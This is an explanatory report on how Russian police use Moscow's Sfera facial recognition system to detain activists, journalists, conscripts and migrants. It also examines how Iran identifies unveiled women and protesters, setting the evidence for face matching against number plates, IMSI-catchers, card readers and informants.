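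In May 2022, Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, stood alone in Pushkin Square with a poster reading "Peace to Ukraine". A little over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to an anti-war protest. They said the facial recognition system had flagged him because of his activism. They let him go after a few hours but detained him again on his way home. An officer of the Centre for Combating Extremism advised him to stay away from demonstrations because he had a young child, which Chernyshov took as a threat. Police stopped him in the metro again in June, August and September. In September, he said, they kept him handcuffed in a cell overnight and used a stun gun on him when he asked them to loosen the cuffs. They released him without charge, and he left Russia soon afterwards. The authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions about him.

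Police were waiting beside Luba Krutenko's carriage when she returned to Moscow by long-distance train on 6 May 2022. Krutenko, an architect, had been arrested twice before for protesting. Tickets for such trains carry the passenger's name and carriage number, so police could have used the booking to find her without using a camera. Three days later, officers in the metro told her that the camera at the payment gate had recognised her. At the police station, she was told that she was on a list of people police wanted to keep away from an anti-war protest that day.

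### Journalists and conscripts

On 12 June 2022, police stopped Pyotr Ivanov, a reporter for the independent outlet SOTA, as soon as he entered the Moscow metro. He was passing through the city on his way home to St Petersburg. He told IPI that he had no criminal record or unpaid fines and had not taken part in recent protests. The officers did not know why Sfera had flagged him, and they released him after several hours. SOTA traced the picture Sfera had used to a post on its own Telegram channel about the release of Ivanov and a colleague in March. Police had detained the two while they were covering an anti-war demonstration. The watchlist apparently included people who had reported on protests as well as people who had attended them.

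In the autumn of 2022, police began using the same alerts to find men for the army. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* cites reports by BBC Russian and Telegram channels that the system flagged at least seven men as "draft dodgers" within a month. Police took them to a station and then to an enlistment office. Officials released some who were not eligible but told at least two to go to the front.

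The system also mistakenly flagged an activist, Yulia Zhivtsova, as a draftee. Police let her go, but charged her with discrediting the army because she had "no to war" tattooed on her palm. She said the system had used a photograph police took of her after an anti-war protest. If so, the software recognised her correctly and the error was in the list, so better face matching would not have prevented it. Her account also supports the suspicion that photographs taken at police stations end up in the recognition system. OVD-Info had found no documented case of this by January 2022.

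The authorities have since regularly used facial recognition to enforce conscription. In April 2025, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* (2025) quoted Timofey Vaskin, a lawyer who helps conscripts, as saying that unlawful detentions of young men had become a massive problem and that the risk was highest in the metro. That October, police detained a 19-year-old there who was contesting his call-up. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) cites the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia as saying that police took him to a conscription centre, where about 20 others were reportedly in the same position. The Insider's *Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders* adds that the group had already appealed against his spring draft order and was preparing a further challenge. Both articles rely on this group,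 which was acting for him. On its account, he was using a legal procedure rather than hiding from the draft.

### How often an alert could be wrong

Even a small error rate can produce many false alerts in a busy metro. Suppose, for illustration, that passengers go through the gates 5 million times a day and the software wrongly matches one passage in every 100,000 to someone on the watchlist. That would produce 50 false alerts a day. If 30 people on the watchlist use the metro that day and the software detects 90% of them, there would also be 27 correct alerts. Only about 35% of the 77 alerts would concern the right person.

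The figures below, also invented, show how a different threshold might change the balance.

| Threshold | False matches | False alerts a day | Listed people detected | Correct share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 29 of 30 | 5% |
| As above | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 27 of 30 | 35% |
| Stricter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 24 of 30 | 83% |

Doubling the number of people on the watchlist would roughly double the false alerts if the threshold stayed the same. If only three listed people travelled that day, the middle setting would produce about three correct alerts and still 50 false ones.

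Sfera's real error rates and watchlist size are unknown. An operator can reject an obviously wrong match before alerting anyone, and officers can check a passenger's documents, but a document check catches a mistake only if the officers know whom they are looking for. The officers who stopped Ivanov did not know why he was on the list, and the woman at Novoperedelkino seems to have told police her name herself. The interviews with detainees don't show how common false matches are, because Reuters was looking at the treatment of government critics. A commuter whom police stopped by mistake and released after five minutes would probably never have contacted a journalist or a human rights group.

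### Since 2023

No known count exists of activists stopped by live alerts in any year after 2022. OVD-Info's total in August 2023 was still 141 preventive detentions, its figure for 2022. Police may have had less reason to make such detentions. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) found that arrests at protests had fallen to about a third of the 2024 level, lower than in any other year of the war. But it also warned that the authorities were concealing more information and that pressure was moving into "gray areas". Short detentions without a charge or court case are also easy to miss.

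The best-documented political cases since then followed the death of Alexei Navalny in prison on 16 February 2024. The news site Semafor reported that the authorities installed several new cameras around the church and cemetery before his funeral in Moscow on 1 March. They let the crowd gather, and police began detaining people over the following days. Police charged Polina Orekhova over a gathering of mourners on 17 February and detained Yegor Komlev outside his home after he attended the funeral, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Police Detain 4 Navalny Mourners Days After Funeral* (2024). Meduza's *Russian authorities using video footage to identify and arrest people* (2024) describes another woman who was charged with displaying a banned symbol because a video had recorded her saying "Glory to the heroes".

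Human Rights Without Frontiers' *After Navalny's death, the repression is alive and well* cites an OVD-Info count of more than 15 people whom police identified from video of the February mourning events and detained afterwards, as in 2021. Some of the footage came from the internet, and the count does not show how many cases involved face-matching software. OVD-Info's spokesman, Dmitry Anisimov, said only that police had "likely" used facial recognition and that it was too early to speak of a trend.

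Official totals are far larger, but they count everyone detained from the federal wanted list, not just protesters and dissidents. In August 2026 Mayor Sobyanin said that Sfera was working in 60 regions and that police had used it to detain more than 30,000 people on that list in a year. He was leading the ruling party's election list at the time, as Vesti's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц* notes, and had an interest in a high number. The figure is not for Moscow alone, and he did not say how many of the 30,000, if any, were wanted in political cases, so it can't be used to estimate how many dissidents the system has caught.

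The size of the camera network is also hard to establish. *Surveillance of the population*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a 2024 report of around 230,000 cameras in Moscow, a third of them connected to facial recognition. That would be about 77,000, fewer than the 105,000 reported in 2020, so the two figures probably count different things. The Face Pay fare system had spread to five other cities by March 2025, and Moscow plans to extend it to all its cross-city suburban rail lines by the end of 2026, according to Moskva 24's *Собянин* (2026). This expansion puts equipment that can recognise faces at more gates, though it does not necessarily mean more police alerts. OVD-Info reported that Kyrgyzstan, where many Russians had gone to avoid the draft, joined the facial recognition system in 2023, which would allow Russia to trace people on its wanted list there.

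The largest known operation in the Moscow metro targeted migrants. At the end of August 2026, police detained about 140 foreigners there in what the interior ministry called an experiment with the "newest technology". The ministry did not explain the technology, but RFE/RL's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* (2026) describes blurred footage of officers checking face matches in an app. Argumenty Nedeli's *Благодаря электронной системе распознавания лиц в московском метро за несколько часов задержали* (2026) reports that the raid took a few hours and quotes the ministry as saying it had never used such search tools in a raid before.

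The people detained were on the ministry's "register of controlled persons", a list of foreigners it considers to be in Russia illegally. Since September 2025, many foreigners in Moscow and the surrounding region have had to send their location to the ministry through a phone app called Amina. If the updates stop for more than three days, the ministry can put them on the register without telling them, so a phone fault could lead to someone being stopped at the metro gates. The ministry said it would hold such raids regularly, including in other regions.

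## Hijab enforcement and protest policing in Iran

Iran announced a plan to use cameras to find unveiled women about two weeks before Mahsa Amini's death set off the protests of 2022. President Ebrahim Raisi had tightened the dress rules by decree in mid-August, according to The New Arab's *Iran to use surveillance tech to catch women defying hijab laws*. Around the start of September, Mohammad Saleh Hashemi Golpayegani explained in an interview how the state would enforce them. He headed the Headquarters for Promoting Virtue and Preventing Vice, a state body that polices Islamic dress and conduct. The Guardian's *Iranian authorities plan to use facial recognition to enforce new hijab law* describes a plan to use facial recognition on public transport. Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died on 16 September in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her for an alleged breach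 of the dress code.

Under the plan, a camera photographs a woman without a headscarf, and software compares her face with the pictures in the national identity database, which holds biometric data on most citizens. If there is a match, the authorities identify her and text her a warning, and later send a fine or a summons.

After the protests, officials promoted cameras more strongly in statements about what the authorities intended to do. Mousa Ghazanfarabadi, the head of parliament's legal and judicial committee, said in October 2022 that cameras would reduce contact between citizens and the police. In March 2023 another member of parliament, Bijan Nobaveh, said that women who ignored warnings could lose phone and internet access. The next month police announced that they would use "smart cameras" in public places and send offenders "the proof and warning messages", according to SBS's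 *Iranian police resort to 'smart' tech to identify and penalise women*.

Because the identity database covers most of the population, searching all of it would also produce many false matches unless the match threshold was very high. Lawmakers may have expected this, since a hijab bill that Biometric Update described in June 2024 would have relied on "trusted observers" to confirm the identity of the women photographed. The bill would have connected all cameras, including those of banks and shops, to the police.

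### Other ways to identify a woman

Iranian police can send a headscarf warning to a car's registered owner by looking up the number plate, without using facial recognition. They were texting drivers about headscarves as early as 2019, as *Surveillance and Secrecy* points out. This sceptical review by Kazemi and Mohajerin appeared in 2023 on Filterwatch, a site that follows digital repression in Iran. Some men with long hair reported receiving the same warnings, apparently because a person or a simple program mistook them for unveiled women and police then looked up their number plates. Matching their faces against the identity database should have returned men's records. The reports are anecdotal, but they fit number plate lookups much better than facial recognition.

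Iranian police also take reports of hijab violations from state-vetted citizens through an app called Nazer. A UN fact-finding mission obtained a copy of the app. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), the user enters a car's number plate and the place, date and time of the alleged violation. The app alerts the police and texts the car's registered owner in real time, warning that police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. A September 2024 update let users report women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

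The authorities in Isfahan identified unveiled women through their phones and identity cards. Filterwatch's *A Battlefield Named Isfahan* (2025) draws on interviews with nearly twenty people, some of whom had received threatening messages, while others worked for institutions or companies involved in the operation. The interviewees described police operators who watched city cameras and texted the location of unveiled women to agents nearby. Some agents carried IMSI-catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast and record the identity number of every SIM card within range. Others carried readers that could take the number from an identity or metro card less than a metre away. Phone companies and government registers then supplied a name and phone number. One woman received a warning within 15 minutes of walking through Naqsh-e Jahan Square with her scarf around her neck.

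Mohsen Mazaheri, who runs the Headquarters' Isfahan branch, denied using city cameras but confirmed 97,500 warnings. Agents walked up to women with card readers, a laborious method they would have had little reason to use if they could have run camera images through reliable face-matching software. They may have lacked such software or not trusted its results.

The authorities can also identify people without facial recognition software. During the 2022 protests, security forces posted pictures on pro-government social media channels and asked followers to name the people in them. Employers, neighbours and officers may know a woman by sight, and a photograph she posts may include her name.

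Mistaken warnings can help to distinguish these methods, because each tends to produce a different kind of error.

| Method | What it identifies | Who might wrongly get the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Face match | A face similar to a stored photograph | Someone who looks like the woman |
| Number plate, read by a camera or entered in Nazer | A car | The owner, when someone else was in the car |
| IMSI-catcher | A SIM card | The SIM's registered owner, or someone else nearby |
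| Card reader | An identity or metro card | The card's owner, when someone else was carrying it |
| Recognition by a person | Someone the observer thinks they know | Anyone the observer confused with her |

A man in Isfahan told Filterwatch that he had lent his identity card to his sister for paperwork. An hour later he received a message telling him to correct her dress. A face match would have led to her record, so the card almost certainly triggered the message in this case.

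Other errors are harder to explain. The mission's later and more detailed paper, the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), cites Iranian media reports of women who received warnings although they had not left home. An IMSI-catcher with a range of several kilometres could have picked up their phones, or the warnings could have resulted from a false face match or a malicious report. Some messages went to fathers and husbands. They gave no time, place or evidence, though the police had promised in 2023 to send proof.

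### The evidence for face matching

The earliest testimony came from Iranians following events from abroad. Shaparak Shajarizadeh, who fled to Canada in 2018 after three arrests over the hijab, says in WIRED's *Iran Says Face Recognition Will ID Women Breaking Hijab Laws* (2023) that some women accused of an offence "were arrested at their homes one or two days later." Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher at the University of Oxford, had heard of women receiving citations by post without having met an officer.

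Both accounts are consistent with facial recognition, but a number plate or an informant could explain them equally well. WIRED acknowledged that police could have identified the women in other ways. The magazine also reported, without giving a source, that traffic officials had used facial recognition since 2020 to fine people and warn women in cars. A camera that reads number plates could have produced the same messages.

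The number of warnings also does not establish whether police used facial recognition. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, states that the morality police have "frequently" used it, and cites reports that more than a million women received texts about the possible confiscation of their vehicles. Police need only a number plate to send such a text. Warnings to pedestrians are more suggestive of facial recognition. Women on foot in Tehran and Mashhad reported them in the spring of 2025. But women in Isfahan also reported them, and agents there were reading phones and cards. In several places, unknown people had photographed women before the texts arrived.

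The best visual evidence of face analysis in use is a picture of a control screen for the Mashhad metro's cameras, which a journalist from the Iranian newspaper Khorasan posted on Instagram in December 2023. According to Abdelilah and Métézeau, the journalist wrote that large screens displayed everyone who passed, along with their age and gender, and asked the city to explain why. Software can estimate age and gender without knowing who someone is, so the screens do not prove that the metro was identifying passengers. But they resemble the promotional videos for FindFace, the Russian face-matching software, and Mashhad's municipality bought a permanent FindFace licence, so the metro was probably able to identify people.

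The UN mission's 2025 findings are firmer on other kinds of surveillance than on facial recognition. The mission found that the state had used drones in April 2024 to check women's dress in Tehran and the south of the country. ABC News' *Women in Iran are going without hijabs* mentions drones at that year's Tehran book fair and on Kish Island, a resort in the Gulf. On facial recognition, the mission wrote only that Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran had "reportedly" installed new software at its entrance gate in April 2024 to monitor female students. Face matching would be much easier there than on a city street, because a university has photographs of its students and far fewer of them to search.

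Shaheen Sardar Ali, one of the mission's members, went further in public, speaking in *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent* of a "chilling" growth in surveillance through apps, drones and "the use of facial recognition technology". The written report is more reliable, because the mission had to have "reasonable grounds to believe" what it included. Iran never let the mission into the country and had answered only five of its 36 requests for information by then. The mission's 2026 paper still refers to the "reported use" of artificial intelligence to identify women. It also describes the Isfahan operation but cites Filterwatch, so it does not independently confirm Filterwatch's account.

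In the second half of 2024, judges increasingly summoned women over the hijab and sentenced some on the basis of "pictures submitted by the police". Most received fines. Here too, the mission does not describe how the police identified the women in the pictures.

The FindFace contracts show that Iranian buyers have had software capable of the announced comparison since at least 2020, which resolves earlier doubts about whether Iran had the technology. The Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry used the software, according to an internal document from its Iranian supplier. It is still unknown how often the agencies searched for a face, whose faces they searched for, or whether any search led to a hijab case.

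The known contracts also don't connect FindFace to the police or the Headquarters for Promoting Virtue, which send most of the warnings. The Guards do take part in hijab enforcement. In April 2024 their Tehran commander announced that they were sending "ambassadors of kindness" to watch women's dress in parks, in markets and on public transport. The Guards could pass names to the police, but no published document shows that they do.

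### Finding protesters

Cameras helped the security forces find people during the protests of 2022. A man called Mansur told Abdelilah and Métézeau that a bank's camera had filmed him handing out leaflets in support of the movement. Security forces obtained the footage, and he believes it led them to his 13-year-old daughter, Hasti. They went to her school to arrest her. She was badly hurt while intelligence agents were pursuing her, and has lasting neurological damage. Mansur's account is credible evidence that the security forces used recorded video, but it does not show how they identified him from it. Someone at the bank or in the neighbourhood might have recognised him.

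Kazemi and Mohajerin likewise found that the government had used long-established street cameras to track down protesters. They saw the appeals for help on social media as a sign that it still relied on basic methods. If software could reliably identify people in the pictures, the security forces would have had less need to ask the public. But the appeals may also have served to frighten people, and even good software can fail to identify people in poor images.

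Much larger protests began on 28 December 2025 over the cost of living and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January 2026, the government cut off the internet and phone lines, and over the following days security forces shot at crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns. Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans put the death toll at 3,117, including members of the security forces. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites a human rights organisation's estimate of more than 7,000, including up to 6,500 protesters, but the mission could not reach a precise figure of its own. Abdelilah and Métézeau refer to early estimates of more than 30,000 killed in 48 hours.

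Protesters believed that cameras could identify them. Many covered their faces, and a video from Shirvan, in the north-east, shows a hooded man climbing a pole and knocking a camera to the ground while a crowd cheers. Nima Fatemi, the cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the FindFace documents, thinks the protesters were right. "I assume that it was operational during this period," he told the reporters, reasoning that the state had the software and needed every resource to put down the protests. He could not verify on the ground that the software was in use.

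That inference is reasonable and consistent with what happened afterwards. By 26 January, the Guards' intelligence arm reported that the authorities had summoned at least 11,000 people. A rights group estimated more than 50,000 arrests by mid-February. Searching recorded video would be a good way to find so many people, but phone records, informants, social media posts and interrogations can also supply names, and the security forces arrested many people at the protests themselves. The UN mission's summary of the arrests does not mention facial recognition, and no published case from these protests shows that FindFace identified a particular person.

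The war that began on 28 February 2026 made the situation even less clear. American and Israeli airstrikes may have damaged cameras, data centres or the agencies that ran the software, but Abdelilah and Métézeau could not assess the losses. The Guards could still send mass texts, which do not require identifying anyone, and on 1 March they warned Iranians by text that they would treat any disruption of security as cooperation with the enemy.

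### Enforcement in 2026

The Hijab and Chastity law would expand surveillance and increase penalties, with prison terms of up to ten years and fines equivalent to as much as $12,000. It was due to take effect on 13 December 2024, but the Supreme National Security Council announced its suspension a day later. In March 2026 it was still awaiting President Masoud Pezeshkian's signature, and there is no sign that he has signed it since. The headscarf remains mandatory under older laws, which still allow police to arrest women and courts to punish them.

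By then, the rules were enforced much less on the street. DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the morality police had disappeared and the warning texts had stopped after the June war with Israel. The UN mission wrote that texts continued during its reporting period, March 2025 to February 2026, but its dated examples come from before the war, so both accounts could be right. The authorities still had the means to send texts, and they updated Nazer in October 2025.

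In April 2026 Al-Monitor found little sign of the white patrol vans in Tehran. By the end of June, women there were going out in sleeveless tops with their hair uncovered, according to RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*. One woman visited a government finance office without a headscarf, and an employee asked her to wear one only until she was past the entrance. Even in conservative Mashhad, a resident said, nobody cared what women wore in cafés or on public transport, though officers still told them to cover their hair around the Imam Reza shrine. Analysts told RFE/RL that the government probably wanted to avoid provoking more unrest after the January killings and the war.

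The authorities continued to pressure businesses and public figures. Social media users told Iran International in June that inspectors were visiting companies and cafés to check for hijab violations. That month a court in Qom sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight members of her band and production team to 74 lashes over a performance with her hair uncovered. Prosecutors in South Khorasan province had ten cafés closed for alleged violations, according to KEYT. Officials can close a café without identifying any customers, which gives owners a reason to enforce the rules themselves.

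By August, morality police patrols were returning and women faced more harassment in the street, according to BBC Persian reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*. Tehran's prosecutor, Ali Salehi, announced a new office for "moral security", reportedly with 12 judges. He said it would act against shops selling "unconventional clothing" and that a monitoring unit continuously reviewed online posts. The office had already had a man and a woman arrested over a video about a religious ceremony. Salehi's reported remarks do not mention street cameras or facial recognition, and investigators can often trace a post's author through the account without either.

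Officials still disagreed in public about how strictly to enforce the hijab. Gholam-Ali Haddad-Adel, a politician related to Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei, said "wartime conditions" prevented the state from focusing on women's clothing. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance* reports that in late September the head of the judiciary, Gholam-Hossein Mohseni Ejei, demanded a tougher response. He wanted to end the "abnormality and nudity" on Iran's streets, "but with prudence and judgment", and said the president and parliament supported him.
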